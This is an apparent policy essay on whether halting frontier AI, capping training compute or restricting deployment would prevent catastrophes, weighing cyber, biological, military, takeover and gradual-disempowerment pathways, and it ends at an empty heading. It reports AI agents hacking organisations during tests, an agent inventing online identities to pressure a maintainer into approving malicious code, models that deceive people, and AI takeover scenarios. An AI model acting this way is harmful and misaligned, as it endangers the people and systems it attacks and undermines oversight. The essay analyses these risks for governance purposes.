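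Kapoor and colleagues doubt that such an AI is as close as many forecasts of rapid self-improvement suggest. When they first tested whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research on their own, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This is compatible with METR's finding, since a tool can double the pace of a research team without being able to replace it. But the rejections are weak reassurance if the tool is improving quickly. Organisational obstacles also slow some uses of AI more than others. A hospital must adopt a new system before patients benefit, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need anyone there to adopt them.

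The case for resilience is strongest against models already in circulation, where a halt would help least. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* argues that millions of AI agents and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, already pose risks that rules for frontier developers cannot address. Better disease surveillance would help against a biological attack whether the attacker used an old model, a new one or none, and it would remain in place if a treaty to halt AI development collapsed.

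### The 2023 argument that a pause would backfire

In 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in giant AI experiments, some opponents argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. They said alignment research advances by trial and error on real systems. A pause would have limited researchers to models no more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which these opponents considered fairly well aligned already. They thought earlier research, which was mostly theoretical because no capable language models existed, had achieved little.

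They also expected progress to be gradual unless a pause interfered. Each generation of well-tested models could then help researchers align a slightly more capable successor. If chips kept improving during a pause, AI might jump suddenly when the pause ended to systems that nobody had learned to handle. Research might also move to countries with weaker safety rules during the pause.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from the same year, made a related case for releasing successively more powerful models. The aim was a "tight feedback loop" in which society would adjust step by step and developers would rarely have to solve a problem on the first attempt.

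The point about feedback has held up best, though it now favours slowing down. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had models that could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so they would have something useful to study during a pause. Advocates of a pause must still explain how researchers would learn to align systems more capable than those they were allowed to build.

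Optimism about alignment has held up less well. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion and Google's three hacks, KTVU reports that Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations and that Meta's Muse hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic found the Claude hacks when it reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had safety concerns. Poorly set up tests, as well as the models' behaviour, contributed to some of these incidents. Meta, for example, blamed a "misconfiguration" that gave its model access to the internet.

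Companies learned from these incidents by building and testing capable models, often without releasing the models to the public. A limit on broad deployment would therefore reduce this feedback less than a limit on training would. The 2023 argument tended to treat training and deployment together.

The expectation of gradual progress is also in doubt. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If he is right, the sudden jump that opponents of a pause feared could happen even without a pause. The 2023 argument would then be a reason to control how a pause ends, but no longer a decisive reason to avoid one.

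### Where the camps disagree

Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and MIRI does not want its halt to be permanent. The dispute is therefore more about four practical judgements than about whether stopping could ever be right.

One disagreement is over how many pathways to catastrophe need frontier capability. MIRI worries most about future models, while RAND emphasises the dangers of models that have already spread.

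Another question is whether delay prevents a catastrophe or only postpones it. Waits of 60 to 90 days are far too short if safety research needs decades, as Barnett and Scher think it might. But if an extra year or two would be enough for most of the research needed, as Amodei hopes, most of a decades-long halt would be unnecessary.

People also disagree about how much harm that halt would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he sees a long halt as a loss of lives. MIRI weighs that loss against the chance of a takeover that nobody could reverse.

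Finally, they disagree about whether a halt is achievable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some US lawmakers want to go further than Amodei and ban superintelligence outright. An American law alone would not stop development in China. Anthropic could postpone its own model without anyone's permission, and a city can prepare for a pandemic by itself, but a halt removes frontier capability from every pathway only if every country able to build frontier models takes part.

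## Does every pathway need frontier capability?

A halt would freeze frontier capability at the level of December 2026, but people could still run and copy existing models and build better software around them. To judge how much a halt could do about each pathway, we can therefore ask whether that pathway could still end in catastrophe if nobody ever trained a stronger model.

### Two meanings of "frontier capability"

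People who say that every pathway needs frontier capability may mean that a catastrophe requires abilities no model has yet, or abilities that only the best models had at first. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023, but anyone can now download a model that outperforms it.

The claim that every pathway needs frontier capability is almost trivially true if it means only that the necessary abilities were once at the frontier, because most of what AI can do today was once there too. But a halt can't remove abilities that existing models already have. To show that a halt would remove nearly all the risk, its advocates have to show that catastrophes require abilities existing models lack, which is much harder.

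The longer governments wait to impose a halt, the smaller the share of the risk it can remove, because more dangerous abilities will already exist. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to break in, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The tests ran with cyber safeguards switched off, and they don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Still, a halt that began when GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's best model might have prevented this ability from being developed, and it is now too late for a halt to do that.

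### Takeover, coups and dependence

Takeover by misaligned AI is the pathway that most clearly needs capability beyond today's. The AI systems would have to defeat everyone who tried to stop them and then stay in control, which includes running the power stations and chip factories they depend on. Existing agents have deceived people without coming close to this. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a case in which an agent invented online identities to pressure an open-source project's maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

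Nobody can prove that millions of copies of an existing model, equipped with better tools, could never take over. But a halt to developing stronger models would at least let safety researchers study a fixed set of models. Today, a stronger model arrives before anyone has finished studying the last one.

A seizure of power by insiders probably needs stronger models too, though this is less certain. Soldiers, police and officials can refuse to support a coup, and AI threatens this protection mainly by making their cooperation unnecessary. Existing models can help a small group with surveillance and propaganda, but they can't replace an army. But people have carried out coups for centuries without AI, so a group that already has most of what it needs might need only a little help from AI.

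It is less clear whether the slow loss of human influence needs frontier capability. Institutions adopt technology slowly, so offices and governments could keep handing work to the models of December 2026 for decades after a halt. But if those models can't do most of what people do, the process would stall with people still in charge of much of society. Even without a single great leap in capability, the process can still depend on many small improvements, which a halt would also prevent.

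### How quickly frontier abilities spread

The risk of deliberate misuse depends partly on who can use existing capabilities, and open-weight models spread those capabilities most widely. Sebastian Raschka, a language model engineer and researcher, measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. He scores all models on one fixed index, then compares the date an open model's weights became public with the date the first closed model scoring at least as well became publicly available.

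According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Raschka found that most of the leading open models were two to six months behind the closed frontier at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. The lag then grows every day until somebody releases a better open model. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, with 337 points, but it was 93 days behind, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

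Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that in September Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months. In July the AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

These figures may make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz suspected that the earlier Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice, and guessed that it was about six months behind.

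Someone who has a model's weights may also lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 specialised chips for running it. The best open model that fits on a single server scores markedly lower. A criminal would probably rent access to the largest models or use a smaller one.

Even the longest of these estimates is under a year. If companies stopped trying to surpass the models of December 2026 but remained free to imitate them, anyone might be able to download equally capable models by late 2027. The treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted would prevent most of this because it limits both open and closed models, though it couldn't remove the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

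### Cyberattacks with existing models

In the autumn of 2026, cheap models began to change how criminals and governments break into computers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers use software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses, learn from failed attempts and run continuously. The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, together with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models.

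One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI warned on 5 December that hackers had been automating several stages of their attacks since at least October, with limited human involvement. According to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, intruders had recently entered an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and systems at the Agriculture Department. American officials suspect hackers linked to China, which denies involvement.

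The attackers broke into systems and stole data, which falls far short of catastrophe. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The tools are also "noisy", which makes them easy to detect, although later versions might be harder to detect.

Existing models can probably do more harm than attackers have asked of them so far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that tracks how quickly AI abilities spread, reports that an open-weight model cheaply produced working attacks from security fixes that users had not yet received. Attack software also makes an unchanged model more effective, so what people can do with models would still grow somewhat even if the models stopped improving.

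An attacker who can break into a network is still far from being able to destroy a society. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* describes an attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025, which Britain and EU countries blame on Russia's security service. Had it succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost electricity in winter. That would have been a serious emergency, but a civilisation-scale disaster would require failures across many countries that lasted long enough to cut off food, water and medical care. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI attacks on critical British infrastructure by 2028, and the agency thinks AI is more likely to scale up familiar methods than to find entirely new flaws.

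Existing models might be capable enough to start such a disaster, but its size would depend on how many systems shared the same weaknesses and how quickly people could fix them. Stronger models would make the disaster more likely, but they wouldn't be necessary.

### Biological misuse

An engineered pandemic is a harder case because one successful attack could spread by itself. The attacker might also need much less than a frontier model. However, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* observes that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project. Most of the debate concerns whether a chatbot could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work.

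The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Novices did biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with access to large language models (LLMs) and some without. Access did not help more people complete the main set of tasks, but so few in either group completed it that the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Those with LLMs did tend to get further.

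One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. Another is that the models often gave incorrect advice, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found when they reviewed the participants' conversations for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Models from 2026 were more accurate. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because they think the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

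Neither explanation strongly supports a halt. If bad advice was the main obstacle, existing models have already begun to remove it. If practical skill was the main obstacle, a stronger model that still gives only written advice might add little, so a halt would gain little by preventing it. A halt would help most if today's models are slightly too weak to be dangerous and the next ones would be strong enough. That is possible, but a trial of models from mid-2025 can't show whether it is true, and better advice does not guarantee a successful experiment.

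Specialised models complicate matters further. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* explains that a fairly small model trained on genetic data can design biological material that a much larger general model might not. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. These models have a frontier of their own, and a rule that applies only to the largest general models might not touch it. (How much computing power dangerous models need, and how fast that amount is falling, is a separate question.)

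The answer to the test for this pathway is "possibly", because some pandemics would require a stronger model, while others would require only an existing model and a sufficiently skilled attacker.

### Automated military decisions

When armed forces let AI help decide whether to attack, the danger depends more on how much authority the model has than on how capable it is. A mediocre model that controls weapons could be more dangerous than an excellent one that only gives advice.

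In 1983 a Soviet warning system far simpler than modern AI mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false, which kept the error from doing harm. If governments remove people like Petrov, or give them only seconds to decide, a similar error by an existing AI model could lead to catastrophe.

Military accidents are the weakest case for the claim that every pathway needs frontier capability, because it is unclear whether removing that capability would reduce the risk. If frontier development halted, governments could still connect existing models to more weapons every year. Stronger models might make war more likely because commanders would trust them more, or less likely because they would make fewer mistakes.

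### What 272 experts expect

A recent survey gives some indication of how much of the total risk comes from takeover and how much from pathways like these. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 categories of AI risk. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers.

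The experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no further measures. These are some of the highest averages:

| Category | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

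The survey counted an outcome as a catastrophe if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions, but an outcome could count without killing anyone. The financial threshold is much lower than most people would expect of the word "catastrophe". British organisations already lose almost $20 billion a year to malicious cyber activity, according to the NCSC, or about $100 billion over five years in a single country.

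The percentages can't simply be combined, either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If the same events caused all of them, the overall chance might be little more than the highest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for an overall chance and think the risks are probably correlated.

A survey of this kind shows which dangers informed people worry about and roughly how much, but not how often such disasters happen, because there is no record to check the answers against. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief.

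Their categories also don't match pathways. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, so it is a component of several pathways rather than a pathway of its own. "Dangerous capabilities" covers deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. It overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks", which combines cyberattacks with biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so the 21.0% for that category is not a figure for military AI alone.

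Above all, the survey had no question about what would happen if nobody trained a stronger model. The experts did estimate the effect of "pragmatic mitigations", meaning sensible and cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. With these in place, they lowered the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%. But each expert had to imagine what the efforts would be, and we can't tell from their answers how much of the remaining 12% would require future models. They also answered before companies built the 2026 models, so some of the capabilities they feared may now exist.

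### Why the threshold matters

Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, as 800 million deaths, have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Different people answered different questions, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. But a disaster that kills a million people should be much easier to cause than one that kills 800 million, and existing models are more likely to be capable enough for the smaller disaster.

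A lower threshold therefore tends to shrink the fraction of risk that depends on future capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann puts the risk of takeover at 40 percentage points and Ben puts it at 1 point. Both think that every takeover would need a model stronger than today's. They also agree about all other catastrophes: these add 2 points of risk under a strict threshold and 20 under a lenient one, and half of them would need a stronger model. If no future contains more than one catastrophe, the arithmetic is as follows:

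| | Total risk | Risk that needs a stronger model | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, strict threshold | 42 points | 41 points | 98% |
| Ann, lenient threshold | 60 points | 50 points | 83% |
| Ben, strict threshold | 3 points | 2 points | 67% |
| Ben, lenient threshold | 21 points | 11 points | 52% |

The lenient threshold lowers both fractions because it adds many smaller disasters but no takeovers. The real effect would probably be larger, since perhaps fewer than half of the added disasters would need a stronger model. Although the fractions are lower, a halt would prevent more catastrophes under the lenient threshold (11 points for Ben instead of 2).

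People who fear takeover most can claim an almost total reduction, such as Ann's 98% under the strict threshold, because takeover makes up nearly all of the risk they count. The harder cases barely change their result. MIRI's researchers reason similarly when they treat wars, cyberattacks and novel pathogens as disasters that humanity could probably survive. Ann and Ben agree about biology, hacking and war, and also that takeover needs stronger models. Their fractions differ only because Ann thinks takeover is forty times as likely as Ben does.

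## Does every pathway need large-scale compute?

Governments can't easily ban a capability, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before a company trains it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by capability, but for this reason they propose limiting compute instead. Such limits work only as long as dangerous models need a lot of compute.

### Training, testing and running

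A pathway may need compute to train a model, to test the research ideas behind it, or to run many copies once it exists.

Training takes the most chips at one time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need about a week for a training run of 10^22 operations and two years for one of 10^24. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 would take 16 chips two centuries or 13,000 chips three months.

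Testing ideas often takes far less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For about half of the techniques, the inventors needed less computing capacity than eight H100 GPUs provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so companies also need big experiments to learn which ideas are worth using.

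The compute needed to run a model grows with the number of copies. One copy can advise a criminal, but doing the work of a whole government would take large data centres.

The slow loss of human influence is the pathway that most clearly needs large-scale compute, since AI can't do the work of hundreds of millions of people without many chips. But it needs those chips mainly to run models, and MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep running the models they already have. A seizure of power by insiders would also require running many copies of a model if AI had to replace soldiers and officials.

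An AI takeover probably requires both a large training run and many copies of the trained system, although a misaligned system might get the compute for those copies by hijacking other people's machines. An engineered pandemic may require neither, because a single copy could give enough help and some specialised biological models are fairly small. A faulty missile-warning system needs hardly any compute.

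AI catastrophe does not require large-scale compute. Limits on training would help most against takeover, and even there their effect would depend on powerful models remaining expensive to train.

### Why compute attracts regulators

AI chips are expensive and specialised, inspectors can count them, and frontier developers need thousands of them. Only a handful of companies, such as TSMC and Samsung, can make the most advanced ones. A better algorithm, by contrast, may be a few lines of code that someone can memorise.

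Limits on compute also apply before a dangerous model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors them over limits based on tests of dangerous capabilities, because a test can't detect a danger nobody thought to look for. It describes compute as an indirect but pragmatic proxy for risk.

These reasons suggest that compute is easy to control, not that every catastrophe needs it. In 1854, London officials removed the handle of a water pump in Soho because a doctor, John Snow, had traced a cholera outbreak to it. The pump was easy to disable, but people could still catch cholera from other contaminated water. Controlling compute may likewise fail to prevent some catastrophes, especially if developers learn to build the same models with fewer chips.

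### Stronger models from smaller training runs

There is good evidence that they are learning to do so. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, many of these models used considerably less, and the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores.

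Anthropic itself had called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent growth in capabilities came from better algorithms, not only from more compute. He warned that a threshold of 10^26 could miss some highly capable models, and said that relying on it alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

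Reinforcement learning has also weakened the link between capability and pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of a model's perplexity before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. A higher capability score means a stronger finished model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
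| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the stronger model. Kaplan worries that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that companies could also use the delay to find better training methods. A limit on total training compute is harder to avoid by switching to reinforcement learning, which also uses compute.

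Progress in pretraining has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026), Cotra and Denain analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

The sevenfold acceleration may not come from algorithms alone, because larger training runs also reduce loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power almost at once. If so, part of the acceleration came from clearing a backlog, which OpenAI can do only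 once. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that more efficient use of compute, rather than more compute, accounts for a very large part of the speed-up in AI research. The published losses alone aren't enough to determine how much algorithms and compute each contributed.

### How a fixed cap erodes

A better guide to the erosion of a cap is the rate at which developers reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today and the rate stays constant, then after t years it takes

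10^26 / 6^t

If the compute required starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls sixfold each year, it will be about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two years (10^26 / 36). It will fall below 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, after about 2.6 years (ln(100) / ln(6)).

Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which would lengthen the 2.6 years to 4.2. The table below shows both rates and converts the operations into the number of H100 chips that could complete the run in three months, on the same assumptions as before.

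| Years from now | Operations (sixfold gain) | Chips (sixfold gain) | Operations (threefold gain) | Chips (threefold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 13,000 | 10^26 | 13,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2,200 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 360 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 60 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 480 |

The number of chips matters because inspectors have to find them. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. At the sixfold rate, a training run that inspectors could probably find today would become easy to miss within three years.

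The calculation may underestimate how effective caps are, because some of the most important algorithmic advances help large training runs more than small ones. An improvement that saves a company 80% of its compute at 10^26 operations may save much less at 10^24. We therefore can't infer exactly what a small, hidden project could achieve from the average rate of progress at the frontier.

The starting point is uncertain too. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its strongest ones, Fable and Mythos, may have used more than 10^26 operations. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall below 10^24 in about 3.2 years if it were 3 × 10^26 today, or about 1.9 years if it were 3 × 10^25. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute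 needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) makes catching up cheaper still. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats it as one form of "drafting", which means using the leader's progress to keep up with less effort. Followers can also copy proven efficiency gains, buy the same training materials at lower prices, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI and would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting.

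But during a halt in frontier development, distillation would mostly transfer existing abilities to smaller models that run on fewer chips. That could make a terrorist's work easier, but it is unlikely to produce a superintelligence, because the available teacher models would be no stronger than today's.

### Better algorithms also depend on compute

McCandlish also stresses that compute remains an important foundation of AI research, according to IT之家. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind similarly credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

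These views are compatible with Kaplan's figures on Claude, because a company may use far more compute for research than for the final training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a company that uses 66% of its compute to make its models more capable. The resulting model can take little compute to train because the company has already run the experiments that showed how to train it.

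The sixfold rate therefore depends partly on the compute that a halt would restrict. A halt would prevent the largest experiments and the training of stronger models that could help with research. It would also discourage investors, and many researchers would give up work that had become illegal. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

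If research effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the yearly gain would drop from a factor of 6 to 6^0.1, or about 1.2, and a hundredfold reduction in compute would take 26 years instead of 2.6. Progress would probably slow less than that, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. If they still made a third of the progress, the same reduction would take about eight years. The sixfold rate would therefore overstate progress under a well-enforced halt, but it is a reasonable warning about a cap on training that leaves research alone.

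The AI Futures Project's Plan A has a different problem because it would require companies to publish their research. backslashN, a LessWrong user, argues that publishing would be safe only if governments monitored every cluster large enough to use the published methods, and that this monitoring would be harder given Anthropic's figures. Another user replies that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so the pause couldn't last as long.

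### Lower caps and limits on research

Advocates of compute limits expect their caps to become outdated. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the caps regularly. If a model used less compute to match an earlier model's results on a broad set of tests, the panel could lower the cap accordingly.

MIRI's draft also allows changes to its limits. It caps training at 10^24 operations for a new model and caps hardware outside a monitored facility at 16 H100 chips. It also caps further training of any model that predates the agreement at 10^23 operations, which addresses models that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and many of them had public weights. Inspectors can't stop people from running those models, but they may be able to prevent the large training runs that would make them much stronger.

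Under the draft, the head of a new technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless a council approved it. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, so either country could block a lasting change.

Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in 2025 took about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the proposed limit. If training became six times more efficient over a year, a developer could then train a comparable model without exceeding the limit, so quick decisions could matter.

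Even so, governments can't lower caps forever. Scher and colleagues suggest the limit of 16 chips might have to fall to eight, but if algorithms kept improving, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. They doubt anyone could monitor all those computers and think it would be wrong to try. The draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose AI, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on an approved list.

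A milder approach would limit the share of compute that companies use for research. In Dean and Larsen's example, research to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, and serving customers takes 51%. Companies would record what their chips were doing, and Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

Someone would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer restricting some harmless work to letting companies relabel dangerous work as harmless. This approach would slow the search for better algorithms without banning it, so caps on training would still become less effective, but more slowly.

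### How inspectors would check a research ban

A research ban is much harder to check than a limit on chips, because eight H100s are enough for many experiments and no known method could find every cluster of that size. Scher lists 28 measures that might help. Some apply to companies allowed to keep serving their existing models but not to improve them. Inspectors could work inside these companies full-time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. To protect trade secrets, AI tools could read the companies' code and alert a human only when they found signs of banned research.

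Other measures would make secret discoveries harder to use. Suppose a few researchers find a much better training method using eight hidden chips. They would probably need a large cluster to build a frontier model with it, and nearly all large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors would review the training code for methods that were not publicly known before the ban.

A government with its own secret data centre could avoid that review. Scher considers this the hardest problem and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have the best chance of exposing such a project. Whistleblowers could receive money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

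Monitoring for secret AI projects works best while AI research depends on people. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so intelligence agencies could watch for experts who disappear, and any expert who joined a secret project might reveal it. If AI systems could do the research themselves, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. OpenAI already reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

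Limits on training would then not be enough, since an existing model could look for algorithms that make those limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once such models exist, governments must control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would take more invasive measures than their draft contains. One option in Scher's later paper is to scan all user prompts and model outputs for signs of banned research. That would work well only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster, because running a model for research takes relatively few chips.

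## Does every pathway need broad deployment?

Of the three components, broad deployment is the least likely to be part of every pathway. Companies use their best models internally before anyone else can use them, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. If a catastrophe began there before a model was released, a rule that applies only at release would take effect too late to prevent it.

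Even a model used outside its developer may not be deployed broadly. For example, an army might let a single AI system interpret its missile warnings, and a fault in that system might be enough to start a war.

### How wide use could cost people their influence

The slow loss of human influence needs broad deployment almost by definition. *Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without them. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, and also without trying to, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

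AI could weaken both kinds of influence in several steps:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most kinds of work. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't.
2. Workers earn a smaller share of income, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens.
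3. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which removes obstacles to replacing more people.
4. People no longer command enough resources to reverse the process. In the worst case, AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy, and they can't afford necessities.

This could happen without anyone misusing AI or any system rebelling. Aligning each system with its owner's wishes would not be enough to prevent it, since owners would still face competitors who had handed more decisions to AI.

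But many institutions do have to adopt it. A model that runs only in its developer's data centre can't cause mass unemployment across a country unless the developer takes over much of the economy itself, which would be closer to a seizure of power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar chain, in which AI becomes capable, its use spreads, and people end up unable to meet their basic needs. It places much of the remedy later in this chain, in how society adopts AI and supports the people it displaces.

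### Misuse needs access

Someone who wants a model's help to make a pathogen needs access to the model. The more people a company serves, the more likely one of them has such a plan. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that testing a model before release can prevent many harms of this kind, including cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

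Access does not always require deployment. A spy could steal the trained weights of a model that was never released, and an employee could misuse the model without stealing anything. METR notes that a company can withdraw a model from customers or stop using it internally, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. Restricting deployment would therefore do much more to stop an ordinary criminal than to stop a foreign intelligence service. It could still prevent most of the risk of an engineered pandemic, because far more people can open an account than can steal weights from a well-defended data centre.

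### The July 2026 incident

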